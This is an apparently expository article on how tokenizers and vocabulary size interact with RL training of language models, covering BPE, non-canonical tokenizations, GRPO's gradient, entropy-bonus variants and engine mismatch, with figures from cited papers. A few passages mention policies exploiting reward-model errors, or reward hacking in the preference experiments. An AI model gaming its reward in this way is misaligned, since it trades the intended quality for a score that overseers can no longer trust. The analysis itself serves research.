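# How tokenization and vocabulary design affect reinforcement learning and reward exploitation in language models

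## Tokens, vocabularies and how reinforcement learning trains on them

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Each token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into token numbers (encoding) and token numbers back into text (decoding). Developers normally build the tokenizer before they train the model and don't change it afterward.

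Reinforcement learning (RL) comes late in training. The model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. The algorithm can directly raise or lower only the probabilities of tokens. The choice of tokenizer could therefore affect how a model explores, how far each update moves it, and how easily it finds outputs that score well for the wrong reasons (reward exploitation).

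### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation networks had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words but had to handle text that could contain any word.

The algorithm starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The number of merges is the only setting. The final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

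Their toy dictionary has four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. It needs eleven starting symbols, including the end-of-word marker, written here as ·. Five pairs tie for most frequent, at two occurrences each, and the published example happens to merge r + · first, then l + o, then lo + w, then e + r·. These four merges bring the vocabulary to fifteen symbols. To encode a word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and replays the merges in order, so *lower*, which is not in the dictionary, becomes low + er·.

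A merge adds a symbol to the vocabulary without removing any. After l and o merge into lo, and lo and w into low, the vocabulary still contains l, o, w, lo and low, because the short pieces are used to spell other words. The fifteen symbols can spell *lower* in nine ways, since each half has three spellings (low, lo + w and l + o + w for the first), but the encoder only ever produces one of the nine. The same is true of real vocabularies. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives the example of *The*, which is a single token in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. *T* and *he* are also tokens, so the model can write the word in one step or two.

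Some leftover pieces stay in the vocabulary but never appear in the encoded training text. Sennrich and colleagues noticed that the merges had absorbed every *safeguar* in their training text into *safeguard*. They found no such symbol at test time and treated the case as a curiosity.

Modern vocabularies are much larger than the toy vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists sizes from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 256,000 for Gemma. A larger vocabulary has room for longer pieces, so the same text usually takes fewer tokens. The usual measure is tokens per byte, which is the number of tokens divided by the number of bytes in the text. A plain English letter takes one byte, so *The* has a third of a token per byte when written as one token and two thirds when written as *T* + *he*.

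### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

A string's canonical tokenization is the token sequence that the encoder produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same string is non-canonical. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, test whether a sequence is canonical by decoding it to text, encoding the text again and comparing the resulting tokens with the original ones.

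Their examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, show that the canonical form can be unintuitive. The sequence *th* + *e* fails the test because the encoder returns the single token *the*. *Th* + *ing* also fails, because its canonical form is *T* + *hing*. BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them and does not look for the longest match. The canonical form may not even be the shortest, since the encoder turns *Th* + *inging* into three tokens, *T* + *hing* + *ing*.

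The number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and even a string as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds. None of them appear in ordinary pretraining, because all of the training text passes through the encoder. The model still assigns each of them some probability because of its last layer.

### From token scores to probabilities

The vocabulary appears inside the model as two tables, each with one row of weights per token. The input embedding matrix converts each token number into a vector that the network can process. At the other end, the output matrix (also called lm_head) converts the network's final internal state *h* into one score per token, by multiplying *h* with that token's row:

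zₙ = wₙ · h

Some models, GPT-2 and Gemma among them, use one matrix for both jobs, while Llama 3 keeps two. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₙ = exp(zₙ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential is never zero, so every token has a probability above zero, however badly it fits the context. Vieira and colleagues point out that this is why some probability always goes to token sequences that the encoder would never produce.

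### States, actions and rewards

In RL, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy, which here is the language model itself, gives each possible action a probability. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the usual setup, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. A rollout is one complete sampled response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that many programs instead treat the whole response as a single action, since there is only one reward, at the end. This changes little for the basic update, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

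Where the reward comes from matters more. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number, often from its internal state at the last token. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, the probability that a judge prefers response *a* to response *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rₐ − r_b)))

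where rₐ and r_b are the two scores, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A reward model is thus an estimate, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer by rule, for example by testing whether the final number in a solution matches the reference answer. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one called Math-Verify. A verifier can have loopholes too, but it doesn't rely on a learned model of good text, and an odd sequence of tokens cannot change its result if the decoded text is the same. Verifiers and reward models are not always sharply separate. For example, DeepSeek trained a reward model on labels that came from a rule in its mathematics experiments (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024).

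### The policy gradient and GRPO

Training seeks to maximise J(θ), the average reward over rollouts, where θ stands for all of the model's weights. The reward itself is a number attached to finished text, so there is nothing in it to differentiate. The way round is the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients:

∇J(θ) = E[ R ∇log p(rollout) ]

Here E means the average over sampled rollouts and R is the reward. The log-probability of the rollout splits into a sum over its tokens. Subtracting a baseline from R, such as the average reward for the prompt, makes the estimate less noisy and, if the baseline does not depend on the rollout in question, leaves its average unchanged. The difference is the advantage A, which expresses how much better the rollout did than expected. The result is the policy gradient:

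∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A ∇log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

The prompt is q, the token at position t is oₜ, and π is the probability the policy gives that token after the prompt and all earlier tokens. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one pushes it down.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, gets its baseline by sampling a group of G responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

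Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight responses are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same value, including the many that had nothing to do with the outcome. The full objective is

J(θ) = E{ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ ] }

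Dividing by |oᵢ|, the length of response i in tokens, gives each response the same total weight regardless of length. Yang and colleagues omit this division because it biases updates toward shorter responses, and they say most follow-up work omits it too. They average over all tokens in the batch instead.

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes as the optimiser takes several steps on one batch. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A token's reward term contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above the upper limit, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below the lower limit. Yang and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.24. In DeepSeek's original experiments, the optimiser took only one step per batch,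 so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect.

The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and GRPO estimates it from the sampled token alone:

Dᵢₜ = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Both probabilities refer to token t of response i, and π_ref comes from a frozen reference model, usually the policy before RL. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, which was 0.04 in DeepSeek's experiments and 0.001 in those of Yang and colleagues. According to Lambert, many programs for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

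### The gradient on the token scores

What does one sampled token do to the scores of the whole vocabulary? Leave the KL penalty aside and consider the first step on a batch, where the ratio is 1. The weight on ∇log π is then just A. For the sampled token k, the softmax gives

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Differentiating with respect to zₖ gives 1 − pₖ. Differentiating with respect to any other score zₙ gives −pₙ. So the gradient is

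A(1 − pₖ) for the sampled token, and −A pₙ for every other token.

Yang and colleagues derive the same expression for the complete objective, with A replaced by a weight that also includes the ratio, the clipping and the KL penalty. The entries always sum to zero because the other tokens together lose what the sampled token gains, in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose that in some context the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9, another 0.01, and all the rest together 0.09. An advantage of +1 pushes the scores as follows.

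| Sampled token | Score of the 0.9 token | Score of the 0.01 token | All other scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.9 token | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| The 0.01 token | −0.90 | +0.99 | −0.09 |

An advantage of −1 flips every sign. If a failed rollout contained the 0.01 token, the update pushes the 0.9 token up by 0.90 at that position, even though the policy did not choose it there.

Each time it is sampled, the improbable token pushes its own score about ten times as hard as the probable one does, but the policy samples it ninety times less often. Weighted by frequency, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for the improbable token and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the probable one. The rare, large pushes from improbable tokens therefore affect single updates and their noise more than the average direction of training. The optimiser also changes weights rather than scores directly, and all tokens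 share those weights, so the scores in a real run will not move exactly as in the table.

Any effect of vocabulary size on the size of these updates must come almost entirely through the probabilities that the model assigns. Yang and colleagues prove that the length of the whole score gradient lies between √(N/(N−1)) and √2 times |A|(1 − pₖ), where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. At N = 32,000, the lower factor already differs from 1 by less than 0.002%.

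### Improbable tokens and under-trained tokens

An improbable token is one to which the policy gives low probability in the current context. Huang and colleagues study tokens such as *wait*, *however* and *perhaps*, which a model sometimes samples at low probability while solving a mathematics problem and which can start a new line of reasoning. They contrast these with tokens such as *cost* and *fine*, which are out of place in such a problem. All five are common English words that appear often in any model's training data.

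An under-trained token is one that the model saw too rarely in training to represent properly in any context. Developers often build the tokenizer on different data from the model, so a string can be frequent enough to earn a token but almost absent from the model's training text. The best-known example is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, with a leading space. Other under-trained tokens are fragments left over from merges, such as *safeguar*. Land and Bartolo prompted models to repeat suspicious tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Some under-trained tokens are also glitch tokens, which make a model behave abnormally.

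The score gradient explains how such tokens arise. Pretraining follows the same formula, with the actual next token of the text replacing the sampled one and A = 1. A token that never occurs in the text receives only the negative term, at every position. Land and Bartolo observe that the output rows of such tokens all move in a similar direction, which lets the model give them strongly negative scores. If the model has a separate input matrix, the input row of such a token stays near its starting value or shrinks toward zero.

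Under-trained tokens are therefore improbable in almost every context, but they make up very few of the tokens that are improbable in any given context. An experiment on *wait* at a probability of 0.01 gives no evidence about an under-trained token like *SolidGoldMagikarp*. In ordinary RL the policy will hardly ever sample it, so its large factor of 1 − p rarely affects training.

### Where the tokenizer enters

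The tokenizer fixes the set of actions. A policy with Llama 2's vocabulary chooses among 32,000 tokens at each step, and a policy with Gemma's chooses among 256,000. RL can reinforce *The* in a single decision only if *The* is a token. When several token sequences produce the same text, the update applies to the one on which the trainer computes the loss. This is normally the canonical sequence, the one the encoder produces. Dong and Qin found that sampled tokens matched the encoder's output in all but 1 of 1,536 rollouts on addition and all but 25 of 768 on school-level word problems. If a trainer keeps only the text and encodes it again, the mismatches cause retokenization drift.

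Tokenization also determines the number of steps. Splitting the same sentence into more tokens produces more decisions, each assigned the same advantage, and a larger divisor |oᵢ|. Length limits are also measured in tokens. Huang and colleagues allow responses of up to 8,192 tokens, which hold less text under a tokenizer that needs more tokens per byte.

The scorer may not receive the exact tokens the policy generated. A verifier checks decoded text. A reward model takes tokens as input, but they may come from a different tokenizer than the policy's. The training library EasyDeL, for instance, accepts a separate tokenizer for each reward model. Decoding and re-encoding the policy's output would then erase any non-canonical tokenization before it could affect the reward. If the reward model instead received the policy's token IDs directly, the non-canonical tokenization could affect its score.

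GRPO applies both the KL penalty and the clipping range per token, so their effect on a piece of text depends on how the tokenizer splits it. With ε = 0.2, the probability of *The* as a single token can grow by a factor of 1.2 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. If the word is split into *T* + *he*, each token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2, so the word's probability can grow by a factor of 1.44.

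## Theory: vocabulary size, exploration bonuses and errors on improbable tokens

An agent that picks at random among ten actions tries each about once in ten steps. If it picked at random among 150,000 tokens, it would try each about once in 150,000 steps, and nearly everything it wrote would be nonsense. Several papers therefore argue that large vocabularies make exploration harder in language models. They also use vocabulary size to explain why the entropy bonus, a standard aid to exploration in games and robotics, has helped language models so little.

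But pretraining concentrates most of a language model's probability on a few tokens before RL begins. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens exceed a given probability in Qwen2.5-7B. On average, fewer than five of its 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. Doubling the vocabulary would therefore not double the number of tokens with a realistic chance of being sampled. Vocabulary size matters mainly when something, such as an entropy bonus, raises the probability of tokens that pretraining made very unlikely.

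### What an entropy bonus pays

The entropy of a policy at one step is H = −Σ pₙ log pₙ, where pₙ is the probability of token n. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when the policy gives one token probability 1, and log N when all N tokens are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds λH to the training objective at every step, where λ sets the strength of the bonus.

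Suppose the policy is certain of one token, and training moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the N − 1 others. The entropy rises from zero to

H = −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log(0.01/(N − 1)) ≈ 0.056 + 0.01 log(N − 1)

| Number of actions | Example | Entropy gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A simple video game | 0.08 |
| 256 | Single bytes | 0.11 |
| 32,000 | Llama 2 | 0.16 |
| 256,000 | Gemma | 0.18 |

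For the same 1%, the bonus is about twice as large with Llama 2's vocabulary as in a game with ten actions. Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama 2's, but this raises the bonus by only 0.02 nats, or 13%. Vocabulary size can help explain why a method from classic RL fails on language models, but it is a weak reason to expect much worse exploration with one subword vocabulary than with another.

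The formula also shows that the bonus can reward the wrong kind of exploration. Giving the whole 1% to a single plausible alternative gains 0.056 nats, whatever the vocabulary size. Spreading it evenly over Gemma's entire vocabulary gains three times as much, although almost all of those tokens are useless.

Since the bonus applies at every token, the total also depends on how many tokens a response takes. A response of T tokens can have an entropy of at most T log N. Going from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to one of 256,000 leaves this maximum unchanged if the same text then takes 17% fewer tokens. The actual reduction depends on the text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic model, reports that raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 markedly reduced the number of tokens in Arabic text but reduced it only slightly in mathematics and code.

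Very small vocabularies do badly by this measure. If a token from a 32,000-token vocabulary covers four bytes on average, spelling it out in bytes raises the maximum from 10.4 to 22.2 nats, because having four times as many steps outweighs having fewer wrong options at each step.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound that contains the same quantity. Consider a policy that has nearly stopped improving on the objective with the bonus, so that the gradient's length is at most ε. Its average reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

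ε²/(2λC) + λ T log(N / M^(1/T))

Here M is the number of optimal responses and C is a constant that depends on the policy. The second term accounts for the reward lost because of the bonus. It grows with T log N and shrinks as M increases. In one of Shen's runs, λ was 0.002, T was 3,072 and the vocabulary had about 152,000 tokens. With a single optimal response, the term is about 73. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, no policy can fall short by more than 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the loss at these settings.

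### How the bonus acts on the tail

Hu and colleagues argue for a much stronger dependence on vocabulary size. They start from the gradient of the entropy,

∇H = −Σ ∇pₙ (1 + log pₙ)

and observe that the factor 1 + log pₙ becomes very large in size as pₙ approaches zero. At least N − 1/δ tokens must have a probability below any threshold δ, because the probabilities sum to one. Added up over this tail, the factors therefore come to at least (N − 1/δ)|1 + log δ|. At δ = 0.0001 this minimum is eleven times as high for Gemma's vocabulary as for Llama 2's, where the entropy calculation found a difference of 13%.

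The two results differ because the sum leaves out ∇pₙ, which shrinks along with pₙ. Differentiating with respect to the token scores includes it:

∂H/∂zₙ = −pₙ (log pₙ + H)

This push on a token's score goes to zero as the token's probability goes to zero. If a total probability of one in a million is spread evenly over all but the most likely of Qwen's 152,064 tokens, the combined push on those tokens' scores is about 0.00003. If the total is 1% instead, the combined push is 0.16, more than 6,000 times as strong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sum is only a diagnostic and that the real update involves further factors.

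The push is therefore weak at first and strengthens as probability leaks away, which may help explain why the outcome depends so sharply on the coefficient. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy exploded by step 40. The distribution over the first token became almost uniform, and the text became gibberish. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion but did little to keep the entropy from collapsing.

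### Small errors over long responses

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *TRE* that longer responses are more likely to contain an unusable token. If the policy gives unusable tokens a total probability of ε at each step, a response of T tokens avoids all of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.1% and 1,000 tokens this is about 37%, so 63% of responses contain at least one unusable token. At 8,192 tokens nearly all of them do. A response with such a token doesn't necessarily fail, since a model can sometimes correct the error. But Huang, Lu and colleagues think errors are harder to recover from in reasoning than in a grid world, because every later token builds on the faulty one.

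They tested the effect of length on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two tasks, MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model with PPO, GRPO's predecessor, which uses a second network to estimate expected rewards. At the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. On MATH, every coefficient they tried lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and from 64.1% to zero at 512 tokens.

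These results are consistent with the compounding argument, but they don't isolate compounding as the cause. The runs without a bonus also improved with more room, so there was less for a bonus to improve. The vocabulary was the same throughout, so the experiment provides evidence about T but not about N.

### Clamped entropy

Three remedies keep the entropy bonus but compute it over selected tokens only, so that scattering probability over the rest earns nothing.

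Shen's version, AEnt, ranks the vocabulary by probability at each step, drops a fixed fraction from the bottom, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses their entropy as the bonus. It raises the bonus coefficient when this clamped entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces it when the entropy rises above an upper one. The reasoning is that a pretrained model's least probable tokens are very unlikely to be right, so moving probability onto them lowers reward without discovering anything.

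Shen illustrates this with a toy task that has a single step and 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 actions earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. The ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only 1 or 5 were. The clamped bonus helped in all of these cases. Shen varied the number of optimal actions but kept the total at 100,000.

In the language-model experiments, Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) on 40,000 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 6,000. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

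| Model | GRPO | GRPO with ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

AEnt also reached GRPO's best score sooner in the first two runs, after 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 in the first and 186 instead of 237 in the second. But for those runs, Shen evaluated each method at the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which inflates every method's score, possibly by different amounts.

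The smaller action space also seems unlikely to have produced the gains. AEnt dropped at least 98% of the actions in the toy task, but only a quarter or a third of the tokens in the language model runs. Dropping a third of Qwen's vocabulary leaves about 102,000 tokens, and scattering 1% of the probability over them adds 0.171 nats of entropy, compared with 0.175 for the full vocabulary. The adjustable coefficient doesn't seem to explain the gains either, because the score stayed about the same when Shen held it constant, although entropy and response length rose sharply. This suggests that the clamping produced the gains, even though by this calculation it should hardly matter. Variation between runs could account for part of the difference.

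### The policy nucleus

Jiang and colleagues narrow the choice much further. Their method, SIREN, has three parts.

The policy nucleus is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. The trainer rescales the probabilities within this set and computes their entropy. It then keeps only the positions in the response where this entropy is highest, on the grounds that most positions merely complete a phrase while a few decide where the reasoning goes. To keep entropy from rising without limit, it penalises the squared difference between the average entropy at the chosen positions and its value at the start of training. Jiang and colleagues call this penalty self-anchoring.

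They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 714 steps on about 46,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem and up to 3,072 tokens per response. The base algorithm was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in percent. "Majority vote" scores the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples, and "single response" is the average accuracy of the samples.

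| Method | Majority vote | Single response |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Dr.GRPO with ordinary bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the nucleus | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the choice of positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without self-anchoring | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Self-anchoring alone | 52.3 | 43.6 |

Removing the nucleus lowers the majority-vote score by 5.4 points, which is the best evidence in any of these papers that restricting the tokens used to compute entropy helps. Yet self-anchoring alone, with entropy computed over the entire vocabulary, achieves 3.6 of the 5.9 points that SIREN gains over Dr.GRPO. Without self-anchoring, entropy rose far too high even with the nucleus and a coefficient of only 0.0001. A likely reason is that the nucleus grows as the policy spreads out, because more tokens are then needed to reach the probability threshold.

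SIREN also scored higher with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, by 2.4 and 2.8 points in the majority vote. Some of the headline results depend on very few problems. The gain of 6.6 points on each of two sets from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, means solving two more problems out of 30. *PAEC* (2026), a later proposal for distributing entropy across a response, criticizes the choice of positions because ignoring the supposedly uncritical ones may discard useful gradient information.

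### Trust-region entropy

TRE, the method of Huang, Lu and colleagues, has two versions. TRE-K computes the entropy over the K tokens with the highest scores. TRE-P uses the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least P, much like the policy nucleus. If that set has only one token, the bonus is zero at that step. Otherwise the trainer rescales the probabilities within the set, computes their entropy, and multiplies it by log N / log S, where S is the size of the set.

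This last factor makes the bonus depend directly on vocabulary size. With K = 2, the multiplier is about 17 for Qwen's vocabulary and would be 15 for Llama 2's. Moving TRE to a model with another tokenizer would therefore change the strength of the bonus slightly, even if its coefficient stayed the same.

The training runs used PPO with a coefficient of 0.001, eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The tasks were MATH, Countdown and a preference task in which a reward model scored responses to general instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and average reward for the third.

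| Model and task | PPO | PPO with ordinary bonus | TRE-K (K = 2) | TRE-P (P = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, preferences | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferences | 2.88 | 2.87 | 2.97 | 3.03 |

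The gains on MATH are around one point, and KL-Cov, a rival method that penalises changes to selected tokens, came within 0.1 points of TRE-P on the smaller model. The results for different set sizes are more informative. On the smaller model, K = 2 did better than 5 or 10 on all three tasks. Raising P from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%. So even the first few additional candidates can do harm, and a policy has those candidates whatever the size of its vocabulary.

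In the preference experiments, the smaller reward model scored its own training data between −3.5 and 4.0, with an average near zero. A policy that averages 3.88 is close to the top of that range. It may write excellent responses or have found outputs that the reward model overrates. Huang, Lu and colleagues treat the reward as the true objective and explicitly leave reward hacking aside.

### No test of vocabulary size itself

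The papers proposing the three remedies don't include experiments that vary the vocabulary. Shen and Huang, Lu and colleagues trained only Qwen models. Jiang and colleagues included a Llama model, but it differs from Qwen in much more than its tokenizer. The papers vary the set of tokens over which they compute the bonus, but the policy can still sample from the full vocabulary.

The closest thing to a direct test is a supervised experiment. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) trained small models to predict the next byte of text and added output classes that were never the right answer, keeping the text, the targets and the rest of the network the same. With 256, 1,024 and 4,096 classes, the validation loss was 2.259, 2.253 and 2.264. These differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the added competition in the softmax did no measurable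 harm. But supervised training lowers the probability of unused classes at every step, and an entropy bonus would push it back up, so the result may not carry over to RL with a bonus. Murugan also notes that classes that are never correct differ from the useful tokens of a larger tokenizer.

Hu and colleagues seek variety through the prompts instead of the tokens. During training, they add a random seed number to half of the prompts, reward entropy on the plain prompts at half weight, and penalise it on the seeded ones. The model can then vary its approach from seed to seed while staying confident within each response. On four models, the average score over five benchmarks was 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO. However, the entropy bonus on the plain prompts still covered the entire vocabulary.

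Designers can also change the set of actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes systems that mask every token that would break a required grammar, and others in which the policy chooses among learned latent actions that a second model turns into tokens. Researchers have tried latent actions only at moderate scale.

### Mismatched engines and Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

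Improbable tokens can cause problems even without an exploration bonus. Most RL systems sample responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both engines use the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they compute slightly different probabilities. This mismatch differs from retokenization drift because the tokens are the same in both engines.

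Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Tail*, describe the disagreement as a small error eₙ in the score of each token, never larger than e_max. By the derivatives of the softmax, the log-probability of token a then shifts by roughly

(1 − pₐ) eₐ − Σ pₙ eₙ

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − pₐ, so the shift can be no larger than 2 e_max (1 − pₐ). If e_max is 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.0198 for one with a probability of 0.01.

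The number of tokens in the vocabulary does not appear in this bound. A token with a probability of one in a billion has a limit of 0.02, hardly more than a token at 1%, so the bound does not single out the extreme tail. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues describe "unbounded divergence" in the tail, but their own result rules this out. Most importantly, real errors may be well below the limit. They reach it only if the sampled token's score is off by the full e_max in one direction and the scores of all the other tokens are off by the full e_max in the opposite direction.

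Their second argument is that the errors on sampled improbable tokens tend to go in one direction. In an exaggerated example, two improbable tokens have equal probabilities in the training engine, but rounding doubles the first one's probability in the sampling engine and halves the second's. The sampler then picks the first token four times as often as the second, so four out of five sampled tokens have too high a sampling probability, even though the errors were symmetrical. Likely tokens mostly avoid this effect because their probabilities barely change.

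Li and colleagues derive the most likely size of this bias for independent errors with standard deviation σ. For an improbable token in a context where the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, their formula gives about 1.8σ². Over a response, the bias adds up while random errors partly cancel, so the accumulated bias eventually exceeds the random part. This happens only after about 5,500 such tokens at σ = 0.01, but after about 55 at σ = 0.1, so the argument depends on how large the errors are in practice. As evidence that they matter, Li and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Liu and colleagues, who found that sampled improbable tokens often had a much higher probability in the sampling engine than in the training engine.

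Their remedy, Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, removes the least probable tokens at every step. A rule they call min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least ρ times that of the most likely token, with ρ = e⁻¹³, or about 0.0000023. This means the token's score must be within 13 of the highest. Each engine applies the rule to its own scores and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, the cutoff is about two in a million, so a word like *wait* with a probability of 1% is kept.

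Pruning changes the objective by at most the maximum reward times the response length T times the largest probability removed at any step. For a maximum reward of 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, this bound is smaller than the maximum reward only if the rule never removes more than about 0.006% of the probability at a step. Li and colleagues expect the loss to be negligible in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the context where the most probability is removed.

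They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, using RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Without correction, training collapsed early as the two engines' probabilities diverged. Truncated importance sampling, which reweights tokens by the ratio of these probabilities and caps the weights, left a persistent gap between them. With pruning, the gap stayed stable and scores on AIME 2025 were higher.

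The best run combined pruning with masked importance sampling, another correction based on that ratio, and beat the peak of the uncorrected run by 26.55%. The uncorrected run used neither method, so this figure does not measure the effect of pruning alone.

The way Li and colleagues filtered responses also fits poorly with the theory of small rounding errors. In every run, they discarded any response containing a token whose probability in the training engine was less than a ten-thousandth of its probability in the sampling engine. Without pruning, a gap that wide requires an error of at least 4.6 in some token's score. If such gaps do occur, ordinary rounding errors are too small to explain them.

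## Theory: KL penalties and clipping under different tokenizers

GRPO computes its KL penalty one token at a time, so the same text might produce 100 penalty terms under one tokenizer and 160 under another. The sum of these terms measures the change in the text and depends very little on the tokenizer. Both their average and clipping, however, depend on how finely the tokenizer splits the text.

### One penalty on the text, another on its tokenization

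Every token sequence decodes to exactly one string. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, use this fact to split a model's probability for a token sequence t into two factors:

P(t) = P(x) P(t | x)

Here x is the decoded string, P(x) is the total probability of all the token sequences that decode to it, and P(t | x) is the share of that total that belongs to t. Writing both the policy π and the reference model π_ref in this way splits the KL divergence between them, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

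KL over token sequences = E[ log π(t)/π_ref(t) ]

= E[ log π(x)/π_ref(x) ] + E[ log π(t | x)/π_ref(t | x) ]

The first term is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over strings. The second is the KL divergence between their distributions over tokenizations of a given string, averaged over strings sampled from the policy.

If every string had only one tokenization, the second term would be zero. The summed penalty would then equal the KL over strings under any tokenizer. Two policies with different tokenizers that had changed their text in the same way would pay the same total. (Training might still change them differently, but that is a separate matter from how the penalty measures a given change.)

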